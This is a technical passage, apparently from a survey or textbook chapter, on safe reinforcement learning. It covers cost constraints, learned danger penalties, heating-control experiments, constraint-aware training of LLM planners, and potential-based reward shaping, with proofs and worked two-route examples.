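If the penalty doesn't grow with overspending, an agent with no budget left has little reason to avoid further costs. A 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues instead bases the penalty on the size of the violation. Moghimi and Ávila Pires count both methods among several attempts to go beyond average costs without stating a constrained problem that expresses the stricter demand. They start from such a problem, the utility-constrained MDP, which limits the expected value of some function of an episode's total cost. Kadota and colleagues proposed it in 2006, but its optimal policies could depend on the whole history of an episode, which made them impractical to learn. If the state includes the running totals, a policy doesn't need the rest of the history for a broad class of these functions.

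One such function is the excess cost, max(0, C − d), where C is the episode's total cost and d is the budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's example of two policies with the same mean cost, the mean excess is 7.5 for the policy with occasional very costly episodes and zero for the other. Moghimi and Ávila Pires adjust a Lagrange multiplier until the mean excess falls to a small tolerance, so they do not have to schedule the penalty by hand. This still limits only an average, so a tolerance of 0.1 would permit an excess of 100 once in 1,000 episodes.

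They tested the method on CarGoal1, a simulated driving task. When they limited only the mean cost, the agent kept the mean slightly below the budget, but individual episodes often exceeded the budget and sometimes reached more than twice that amount. When they limited the excess over the budget, it fell almost to zero with a relatively small loss of return. They also report that the method earned higher returns than every method they compared it with on all 16 navigation tasks in the benchmark. This gain from a stricter constraint may be surprising because the benchmark measures only average cost, but the researchers note that earlier methods with stricter constraints had shown similar gains.

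### Learned danger signals

The remaining budget changes only after the agent has incurred a cost. Intrinsic fear, which Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2016, gives an earlier warning. A classifier learns from past episodes to estimate F(s), the probability that a disaster will follow within a set number of steps. The agent then learns its Q-values from the target

r + γ max Q(s', a') − λF(s')

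In the two-route example, the hazard follows the second action of the short route. Once the classifier has been trained on a few examples of this, the agent receives a penalty after the first action. The agent must still experience some disasters to train the classifier, and the designer must still choose λ. The classifier may also assign a high probability of disaster to a state that is safe if the agent acts correctly, such as a narrow bridge. The agent might then avoid the bridge even when the best safe route crosses it.

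Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, get an early signal by examining the policy's decisions. The designer writes rules, each of which specifies a region of states and an action to avoid there, for example "do not drive forward at this speed when an obstacle is this close". The penalty is the fraction of the region in which the policy would choose the forbidden action. Calculating this fraction exactly for a neural network is an NP-complete problem and would take too long during training, so the algorithm estimates it:

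1. Find the rules whose regions contain the current state.
2. Draw m random states from each of these regions.
3. Run the policy's network on each one and check whether it would choose the forbidden action.
4. Divide the number of violations by the number of states drawn.

Suppose the network scores three actions 3, 1 and 2 in one of these states, and the first action is forbidden. The state counts as a violation because the forbidden action has the highest score. If 30 out of 100 states are violations, the penalty is 0.3, even if the robot has not hit anything. Unlike Hao's proximity penalty, this penalty is zero near an obstacle if the policy would act safely there.

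If the robot has an accident that no rule covers, the algorithm adds a rule that forbids the same action in a fixed area around the state where the accident happened. Each new rule forbids only one action, although several might be dangerous. Marchesini and colleagues report that, in robot navigation and standard benchmark tasks, agents with this penalty visited far fewer unsafe states than agents with ordinary cost signals. They acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee and assumes the designer knows the task well enough to write the initial rules.

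### Rewarding costs below the limit

Some penalty methods do nothing until the policy's expected cost passes the limit, at which point the full penalty suddenly affects learning. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the change gradual by giving a bonus below the limit. Let x be the estimated expected cost minus d. Their method, IP3O, adds η·f(x) to the loss that the agent minimises, where η now stands for the weight of the penalty and

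- f(x) = x, if x is zero or more;
- f(x) = α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x is below zero.

Above the limit, f is an ordinary penalty. Below it, f is negative and lowers the loss, so it acts as a bonus. With α = 1, the bonus before weighting is 0.63 at one unit below the limit, 0.95 at three units and never more than 1. An agent already well within the limit therefore gains little from becoming more cautious. A bonus that kept growing could outweigh the task reward and teach the agent not to attempt the task.

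Hazra and colleagues present a theorem that IP3O finds a solution to the original constrained problem if η is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier. This doesn't hold in the two-route example with d = 0.5, where the multiplier on the undiscounted cost is 0.159. With η = 0.2 and α = 1, the loss is lowest when the agent takes the short route 27% of the time, although the limit allows 50%, and the return is 0.741 instead of 0.778. At the limit, the bonus still grows as cost falls, so a weight above the multiplier pushes the policy further inside the limit. With α = 0.1, the agent takes the short route 48% of the time, so a small α recovers nearly all the lost return. A second theorem bounds the method's worst-case error, with a term that grows with both η and α. The bonus is better seen as a way to create a safety margin than as an exact substitute for the constraint.

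### A comparison in heating control

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared a fixed penalty, a Lagrange multiplier and a filter on actions in the same task. A policy controls the airflow and heating of simulated commercial buildings every five minutes. It should keep each zone's temperature within a comfort band while using little energy and emitting little carbon. The standard reward is

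−(0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions)

The first agent used this reward unchanged, so 0.6 was its fixed penalty weight. The second multiplied the comfort term by λ, which started at 1 and increased while the average weighted comfort loss exceeded 0.0003 per step. The third used the standard reward, but a projection layer replaced each action with the nearest one that, according to a simple heat model, would keep the zone within its band. The agents otherwise had the same network and training settings, and all three received the heat model's predictions as inputs.

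Each cell of the table gives the total loss followed by the weighted comfort loss, both in thousandths per step. Lower is better.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

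With projection, the agent kept the rooms comfortable from the first evaluation, when the other two methods had about 150 times as much comfort loss. The multiplier gave the lowest total loss in the end, but its final comfort loss in the evaluation buildings was 1.6 thousandths, still about five times the threshold of 0.3 thousandths. The multiplier climbed to 61 in one long run and 50 in the other. Comfort loss during training fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty. So in this experiment, the multiplier mostly acted as a penalty that kept growing and never settled at a suitable value.

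The fixed penalty was large enough that the best policy under it would have kept the rooms comfortable, but the agent did not learn that policy. Chen and colleagues estimated how large the comfort weight had to be by testing controllers that choose each action by optimising over the heat model's predictions. On the training buildings, the weight needed was about 0.15, and the fixed penalty used 0.6. The researchers suspect that each zone's contribution was hard to detect because all zones shared one reward, and that the growing multiplier made the signal stronger.

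With the same controllers, a penalty that suits one set of buildings can be too small for another. Compared with a hard constraint, a penalty weight of 3,000 (in the controller's own units) gave a score 7.5% worse on the 30 training scenarios and 379% worse on 48 new buildings. A weight of 10,000 was slightly better than the hard constraint in training, but 3.9% worse on the new buildings.

The projection agent's total loss rose again after about 1.3 million steps because it used more energy and emitted more carbon. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause. One possible cause is that the learning algorithm credited the action the policy chose, although the building received a different one. Only two runs per method went beyond 400,000 steps, and the evaluation covered four scenarios of seven days each, so the evidence on long training is thin. On the hidden test buildings of the competition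 that supplied the task, policies saved at 1.2 million steps had losses of 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0354 with the multiplier and 0.0499 with projection. The controller that optimised over the heat model with a hard constraint had a loss of 0.0119, about a third of the best learned policy's.

### Language models that write plans

Projection needs a transition model, which predicts the outcome of an action. Training a language model to write plans under stated constraints often doesn't require one, because a program can check the finished plan. In the TravelPlanner benchmark, for example, a model writes an itinerary that must respect common sense and the user's stated requirements, such as a budget. A checker tests every constraint without booking anything. The extra reward can therefore come from the checker or from the language model's own output probabilities.

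Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, use output probabilities. Their reward for a plan y written in response to a request x is

R(x, y) = R_task(x, y) + α · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x without the constraints))

R_task is 1 if the plan passes the task's test and 0 otherwise. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the model's probabilities given the full request with its probabilities given the request without the constraint text. If the model ignores the constraints, the two distributions are the same and the extra reward is zero.

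This term rewards the model for changing its output in response to the constraints, whether or not the change obeys them. Suppose that a request rules out driving and that, without this constraint, the model would choose a train or a car with equal probability. The divergence is 0.37 whether the constraint raises the probability of the train or of the car to 0.9. Only the task reward distinguishes these cases, so the method depends on a reliable checker. Qi and colleagues gave the extra term a very small weight, α = 0.001.

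Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, was trained on three benchmarks. Two of these were BlocksWorld, which consists of block-stacking problems, and T-Eval, which tests how well a model plans its use of software tools.

| Training | BlocksWorld accuracy | TravelPlanner, all constraints met | T-Eval F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 2.2% | 84.2 |
| Task reward only | 73.8% | 45.0% | 87.3 |
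| CARL | 77.2% | 56.1% | 88.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the task reward. CARL's further gain is clearest on TravelPlanner, where it produced 20 more valid plans out of 180. On BlocksWorld it solved 17 more problems out of 500, a difference small enough that repeated training runs are needed to confirm it. One check supports the researchers' explanation. When they removed the goal instead of the constraints from the comparison request, BlocksWorld accuracy was 70.4%, lower than with the task reward alone, so the gain depends on which part of the request is left out. A much smaller model learned nothing from the task reward alone because none of its plans succeeded, but CARL's extra term still gave it something to learn from.

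Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, address the same shortage of successful plans by giving partial credit. Their version of TravelPlanner is harder, because the model has to find flights, hotels and restaurants itself with search tools. The results are therefore not directly comparable with CARL's. A plan in the wrong format receives nothing. Otherwise its reward is

λ₁ × (share of common-sense constraints met) + λ₂ × (share of user constraints met) + λ₃ × (1 if all common-sense constraints are met) + λ₄ × (1 if all user constraints are met) + λ₅ × (1 if everything is met)

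The researchers tested three sets of weights. Stage 1 sets all five weights to 1, stage 2 sets λ₁ and λ₂ to 0, and stage 3 keeps only λ₅. A plan that meets all the user constraints and three quarters of the common-sense constraints receives 2.75 in stage 1, 1 in stage 2 and 0 in stage 3. The researchers also tested a curriculum that moves through the stages in order.

Zhu and colleagues point out that all three stages have the same optimal policy, because every request has at least one valid plan and a valid plan earns the maximum in each stage. However, the stages can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose one model writes a fully valid plan half the time and an unreadable one otherwise. Its average reward in stage 1 is 2.5. A second model always meets every common-sense constraint and 90% of the user constraints, so it earns 2.9 despite never writing a valid plan. Partial credit could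 favour the second model if training stops before either becomes perfect. Potential-based shaping avoids this under its stated conditions because it preserves the ranking of imperfect policies too.

The smaller of two models needed partial credit. The percentages below are the shares of 1,000 test requests with a fully valid plan after 500 training steps, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

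| Weights | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | 39.9 ± 4.3% | 42.3 ± 8.0% |
| Stage 2 | 13.3 ± 23.2% | 44.1 ± 9.4% |
| Stage 3 | 0% | 44.3 ± 14.1% |
| Curriculum | 27.1 ± 12.6% | 47.0 ± 6.9% |

Before training, the smaller model never produced a plan in a valid format. It failed in all five runs with the stage 3 weights, like the agent at the fork that never completes a route. The larger model occasionally wrote a valid plan before training, and the differences between its four results are not statistically significant.

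With longer training on the stage 1 weights, the two models reached 56.4% and 56.9%, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5, which had no training on the task. The smaller model needed about 3.5 times less computation to reach 90% of the larger model's best result. The trained models still broke at least one constraint in more than 40% of their plans. Zhu and colleagues cite a system that passes TravelPlanner's constraints to an external solver and produces correct plans 93.9% of the time.

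## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewarding progress can distract an agent from its task. In a 1998 experiment described in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

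Klassen gives a simple version of the problem. Each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100, without discounting. The designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 together, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the pair earns −2, and the agent does better to continue to the goal.

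Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives the extra reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

They proved that this extra reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks.

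### The proof

Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Discounted back to the start, the extra rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each state between the first and the last contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The whole sum is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

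If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. If the task ends, the designer can set the final state's potential to zero. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence because it does not choose its starting state. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount.

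Klassen's slides give a second proof, which uses Q-values. The best Q-values for the original task satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s', a')]

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the same equation with the shaped reward in place of r and Q − Φ in place of Q, so the optimal Q-values under the shaped reward are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The same Φ(s) is subtracted from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore equally close to optimal in the original task.

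### Extra rewards of other forms

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If no potential produces a given extra reward F, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, every policy that is optimal with F is suboptimal without it. These probabilities and this task reward are chosen after F is fixed, so the converse concerns a designer who does not know the environment's dynamics. It does not imply that F changes the best policy in every task.

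A fixed penalty for entering the hazard, for example, is not potential-based, because the agent gets nothing back when it leaves. In the two-route example, a penalty of 0.1 leaves the short route best, but it would change the best policy if the safe route took 5 actions instead of 8.

### Why an unsafe best policy stays unsafe

For a designer who wants the agent to avoid the hazard, the theorem is bad news. With any potential, the returns at the fork are:

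- short route: 0.857 − Φ(s₀)
- safe route: 0.698 − Φ(s₀)

The short route keeps its lead of 0.159. Potential-based shaping alone cannot make an unsafe best policy safe.

Even a very low potential on the hazard does not change the best policy. If Φ is −10 in the hazard and 0 everywhere else, the agent receives 0.95 × (−10) = −9.5 when it enters the hazard and +10 when it leaves on the next step. Discounted to the fork, these are −9.025 and +9.025, so the reward for leaving cancels the penalty for entering.

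A potential that is ideal for fast learning can lead the agent into danger sooner. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if Φ(s) is the return of the best policy from s. In the two-route example, if the agent cannot turn back, this potential makes every shaped reward on the short route zero, while the first step on the safe route earns −0.159. After trying each action once, the agent can tell that the short route, which goes through the hazard, earns more reward.

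Potential-based shaping is more useful when combined with a method that changes the best policy. With a penalty of 0.2, the short route returns 0.667 and the safe route is best. A potential that rises along the safe route can then help the agent find it, and a badly chosen potential cannot make the short route best again. Shaping can be combined with a shield in the same way.

### Shaping the reward or the cost in a CMDP

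In a CMDP, the best permitted policy is often not the best policy overall, so it would not be enough for shaping to preserve only the overall best. Potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of all policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if the start state is random, every policy's return falls by the average of Φ(s₀).

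Shaping the task reward therefore does not change the solution of a CMDP. In the two-route example with d = 0.1, a potential of Φ(s₀) = 0.5 lowers the return of the best permitted mixture of routes from 0.714 to 0.214, and the return of the safe route from 0.698 to 0.198. The costs do not change, so the constraint permits the same policies, and the same mixture is still the best of them. The correct Lagrange multiplier also stays the same, because it depends on the difference between the returns.

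A designer can shape the cost signal in the same way, with a separate potential Ψ and the discount factor for costs. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, gives the transformation for costs. This shaping can warn the agent of a hazard earlier. In the two-route example, where entering the hazard costs 1, let Ψ be 1 in the state just before the hazard and 0 elsewhere. The first action on the short route now costs 1, and the second costs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The total is the same, but the agent incurs the cost one step earlier, at the fork where it chooses a route.

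Cost shaping can go wrong if the start state has a non-zero potential, because this shifts every policy's measured cost by −Ψ(s₀). If Ψ is 0.5 at the fork, a policy that takes the short route with probability x has a measured cost of x − 0.5. If the designer leaves the limit at 0.1, the agent may take the short route up to 60% of the time instead of 10%. With Ψ = −0.5 at the fork, the measured cost is x + 0.5, and no policy meets the limit. The designer must either replace the limit d with d − Ψ(s₀) or set Ψ(s₀) = 0. If the start state is random, the correction uses the average of Ψ(s₀).

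### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires γⁿΦ(sₙ) to vanish. When episodes end, a non-zero potential in the final state can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first state, which has no reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1).

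The error can also occur with a single goal. Suppose that a designer adds 0.1 to the reward for every step in the two-route example. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a constant extra reward c has the same effect as a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), which here is −2 in every state, including the goal. The returns are now:

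- short route: 0.857 + 0.371 = 1.228
- safe route: 0.698 + 0.673 = 1.371

The agent switches to the safe route only because that route is longer, which gives it more time to collect the extra reward. If the hazard were on the longer route, the same extra reward would lead the agent into it.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. In this example, the final action then earns 0 − (−2) = 2 in shaping reward instead of 0.1. Both routes gain exactly 2 from shaping, so the short route again leads by 0.159. The rule also covers episodes cut short by a time limit. A state where one episode ends can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue through it.

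Grześ explains that giving no shaping reward on the last step, as he had earlier proposed, does not solve the problem, because the potential of the second-to-last state stays in the return. The potential of a terminal state must be zero, so a designer cannot use a low potential to punish a collision that ends the episode.

### The link to initial Q-values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how this kind of shaping affects learning. He compares two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that corrects its Q-value estimates after every step. The first agent receives potential-based rewards. The second receives only the task reward, but each of its initial estimates is higher by Φ(s). After each step, the agents correct their estimates in proportion to these errors:

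- with shaping: r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)
- without shaping: r + γ max Q'(s', a') − Q'(s, a)

If Q' equals Q + Φ in every state, the two errors are identical. Both estimates change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s) after the update. By induction, the difference stays the same throughout training, as long as both agents have the same experiences.

They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. The usual way of exploring, which takes a random action with probability ε, meets this condition. Wiewiora extends the result to several related algorithms, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks.

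The equivalence implies that a potential can make training safer only temporarily. If potentials are high along the safe route and low along the short one, the agent may initially spend more time on the safe route and enter the hazard less often. As experience replaces the initial estimates, however, the agent learns that the short route yields more reward.

Some methods give each action its own potential, Φ(s, a). This subtracts different amounts from the Q-values in a state, which can change which one is highest. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) therefore requires the agent to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. The correction restores the actions' original ranking, so the potential can't be used to rank a dangerous action lower.

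### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as the agent learns more about the environment. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible if the extra reward at step k is

γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the version of the potential in use at step k. The value that the agent receives on arriving in a state must be the same one that it gives up on leaving. Suppose that it arrives when the potential is 1 and the designer then raises the potential to 3. If the program subtracts 3 when the agent leaves, the difference of 2 stays in the return and the proof fails. The potentials must also be bounded, or the final potential must be fixed independently of the agent's last action, normally at zero.

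This condition is easy to violate when an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing the arrival term with a newer potential while keeping the old departure term. Recomputing both terms with the current potential restores the ordinary potential-based form. But the agent then learns from rewards that keep changing, and the theorem does not cover how that affects learning.

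Bahrpeyma also distinguishes these cases from a fixed potential on a larger state. For example, a potential that depends on the memory state of a rule's automaton changes during an episode, but it is a fixed function of the pair (s, q). The original theorem covers it if the agent observes both s and q. He argues that when the potential depends on the agent's changing estimates, any guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those estimates and does not automatically hold for the original MDP.

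### Converting other bonuses

Many useful extra rewards are not differences of potentials. Exploration bonuses, for instance, reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and often depend on everything it has seen so far. They can also change the best policy, so that an agent may neglect its task and stay in front of a source of random noise, which always looks new.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* proposes policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which reduces the weight of the bonus linearly from 1 to 0 during training. The agent finishes training on the original reward alone, so the best policy is unchanged. The bonus has to end early enough for the agent to unlearn any bad behavior it encouraged.

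Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) adds the bonus during the episode and cancels it on the last step. For a bonus of F received k steps before the end, it subtracts F/γᵏ, which cancels the bonus exactly after discounting. (*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints the formula with k + 1 in place of k, apparently a misprint, since the bonuses would not cancel.) A later version, generalized reward matching (GRM), can instead cancel each bonus after a fixed delay. Both methods need episodes that end, and the bonus at each step must not depend on later actions.

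Passing a safety penalty through PBIM removes its effect. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for entering the hazard and reaches the goal two actions later. At the goal, PBIM adds 1/0.95² = 1.108, which cancels the penalty after discounting, so the short route's return is again 0.857. A designer who uses both a safety penalty and an exploration bonus should treat the penalty as part of the task reward and convert only the bonus.

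The deductions that cancel earlier bonuses can become very large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the deduction for the first bonus is about 23,000 times the bonus itself. This may help explain why Forbes and colleagues found that none of PIES, PBIM and GRM did better than an ordinary exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns any reward.

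Forbes and colleagues propose action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which changes a bonus only where it would alter the best action. Let V_E be the best task return from state s, and let Q_E be the best task return after taking action a. V_I is the most bonus the agent can collect from s while following a policy that is optimal for the task. ADOPS replaces the bonus F with F', under these rules:

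- if a is worse than the best action, it lowers the bonus where necessary so that Q_E + F' + γV_I(s') stays below V_E + V_I;
- if a is a best action, it raises the bonus where necessary so that the same sum is at least V_E + V_I.

In the two-route example, a single bonus of 0.3 for the first action on the safe route would raise that route's return to 0.998, above the short route's 0.857. ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 0.159. It would leave a bonus of 0.1 unchanged, whereas PBIM would cancel it at the end. Neither ADOPS nor potential-based shaping makes the safe route best.

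ADOPS does not contradict the converse theorem, because it relies on knowledge of the task's dynamics and rewards through V_E and Q_E. In practice, the agent has only estimates of these values, and errors in them can make the correction wrong. Bahrpeyma also lists the assumption that the training algorithm settles on stable policies. But ADOPS does not require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. Forbes and colleagues report that it outperformed the ordinary exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

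ADOPS has a drawback in a CMDP, because it preserves the best policies but not the ordering of the others. Suppose the limit is zero and a second safe route takes 12 actions and returns 0.569. A bonus of 0.2 raises its return to 0.769. This is still below the short route's 0.857, so ADOPS does not reduce the bonus. But the constraint rules out the short route, and the 12-action route now has a higher return than the 8-action route, which returns 0.698. Potential-based shaping would have kept the two safe routes in order. Adding a large enough safety penalty to the task reward first also avoids the problem, because ADOPS then compares the bonus with the best safe route and cuts it to just under 0.130.

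### Scale and offset

None of these guarantees ensures that a potential speeds up learning. Müller and Kudenko studied how the size of the potentials matters. Suppose that all Q-value estimates start at Q₀. After the agent first tries an action that doesn't end the episode, its estimate rises only if

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

Steps towards the goal should meet this condition and steps away should not. But with r = 0 and Q₀ = 0, a step that slightly raises a positive potential can fail it because of discounting. At γ = 0.95 and Φ(s) = 0.8, a step must raise the potential by more than 0.042. On a 25-by-25 grid, a potential that rises evenly from 0 in the far corner to 1 at the goal gains only 0.021 per step. Once the potential passes about 0.4, every step towards the goal has a negative shaping reward, so untried actions look better.

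Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially, such as 32 to the power of the original potential. On the same grid, each step towards the goal multiplies this potential by 1.075. Since 0.95 × 1.075 is 1.021, the shaping reward is positive at every distance.

The potentials also should not be too large compared with the task reward. If the goal pays 1 and the potential just before it is 10, the last step earns 1 − 10 = −9. The best policy is still to reach the goal, but the agent's first success lowers its value estimate for the action that achieved it. For this kind of task with Q₀ = 0, the researchers derive a range of 0 to 1 for the potentials.

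Adding a constant to the potentials can correct a mismatch between the rewards and the initial estimates. If the designer adds b/(γ − 1) to every potential except those of final states, each step that does not end the episode earns b more. Müller and Kudenko recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the usual reward per step. They tested this with Q-learning in a grid where the potential measured the distance to the goal perfectly, using initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95.

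When only reaching the goal gave a reward, the recommended offsets were −0.05, 0 and 0.05. For each initial estimate, only the matching offset led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps. So even with perfect guidance, an error of 0.05 per step was enough to prevent this.

When every step gave a reward of −1, the recommended offsets were close to 1. Again, only the matching offset worked, but while some of the five training runs converged quickly, others got stuck. An offset of 1 adds −20 to the potential of every state that is not final. The final potential must be zero to preserve the best policy, so the agent gains 20 from the offset when an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. This gain can still mislead the agent for a long time. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

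The researchers also trained small neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step. Offsets of zero or less led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, but the agent barely learned the task with positive offsets. In Mountain Car, the reward is −1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved this task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1, and 1 gave the best policies. These results agree with the formula, although both tasks are simple.

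Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, compared potentials from different sources. Their simulated robots lacked some sensor readings, and the researchers learned the potentials from recordings of robots that had them. Over 18 tasks, the median best return relative to an agent without shaping was 1.09 for their method, which allows for the missing readings, and 0.85 and 0.98 for two methods that do not. The mean for their method was 1.29, but one task accounts for more than half of the gain over no shaping. They found that shaping helped most when they multiplied its rewards by a factor of at most 1.

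### Multi-step returns

The learning algorithm can remove much of the benefit of a potential. Q-learning updates its estimates from one step at a time, so it receives the full shaping reward for each step. Other algorithms judge an action by the rewards over many steps. Over n steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is now the state in which the agent took the action. The potentials in between cancel, as they do in the proof. If the sum runs to the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every action and gives the agent no guidance.

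Juliani and colleagues cite this cancellation as their reason for not using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that commonly uses multi-step returns. They did not test the effect, but it can be large. PPO usually averages over returns of different lengths, with a mixing weight m between 0 (one step only) and 1 (the whole episode). If the agent's value estimates all start at zero, the next state's potential has a weight of γ(1 − m) in the agent's first estimate of how good an action is. At m = 0.95, this is a twentieth of its weight with one-step updates. The potentials of later states also contribute, with weights that shrink at every step.

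## Rewards computed from written safety rules

A designer can also derive an extra reward from a written rule. A program runs the rule's automaton alongside the agent and, after each step, adds a reward or penalty based on how the automaton's state changed. This requires no model of the environment, because the program only uses the labels of past events.

### Potentials on an automaton

We can extend the rule that the car must not drive before the gate opens by also requiring the car to eventually be outside. The automaton keeps its three memory states ("waiting", "opened" and "violated") and gains a fourth, "outside". This is an accepting state, which means the car has done everything the rule requires.

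Suppose that leaving through the open gate pays a task reward of 1, and that both "outside" and "violated" end the episode. The designer sets the potential to 0.5 for "waiting", 1 for "opened" and 0 for the two final states. With γ = 0.95, the rewards are:

| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting → waiting | 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025 | 0 |
| Waiting → opened | 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.45 | 0 |
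| Opened → opened | 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 | 0 |
| Opened → outside | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| Waiting → violated | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The car earns 0.45 as soon as it opens the gate, so it can learn to press the button before it has ever got out. But the potentials do not make violations less attractive. A car that opens the gate and leaves on the next step collects 0.45 − 0.95 = −0.5 in shaping rewards, and so does a car that drives at the closed gate immediately. The violation is a bad choice here only because it ends the episode without a task reward. If the car could break through the barrier and still collect the task reward of 1, its return would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 for opening the gate first.

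### Goals and prohibitions

These potentials measure how close the automaton is to acceptance, which works for a goal because each move towards the accepting state is progress. A pure safety rule has no goal to reach, so the only event left to measure is a violation. For example, if the car did not have to get outside, it could satisfy the gate rule by standing still.

For the simplest safety rules, an automaton can't measure how close the agent is to a violation. The automaton for "never enter the hazard" has two memory states, "safe" and "violated", so its potential is the same whether the agent is one step from the hazard or a hundred. Many of Goodall and Belardinelli's test tasks have automata of this kind, including a Pacman game in which the agent must avoid a ghost.

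Distance in an automaton can also be a misleading measure of progress towards a goal. "Waiting" is one transition from "opened", but the button the agent has to press might be on the other side of the car park.

### Restraining bolts and reward machines

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced restraining bolts in 2019, named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*. A bolt is a separate module with its own sensors and rules, which are written in a version of LTL for finite runs. It gives the agent an extra reward when a run satisfies a rule. The agent does not need to detect the facts that the rules mention. The researchers proved that it can learn the best policy by observing only its own state and the states of the bolt's automata. For example, a robot that serves drinks at a party may be unable to tell how old the guests are, but the bolt can detect their ages and reward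 the robot for not serving alcohol to minors.

The restraining bolt's rewards are not differences of potentials, so they can change the best policy. This change is necessary if the robot would otherwise break the rules. The designer still has to decide how large the rewards should be, as with a fixed penalty.

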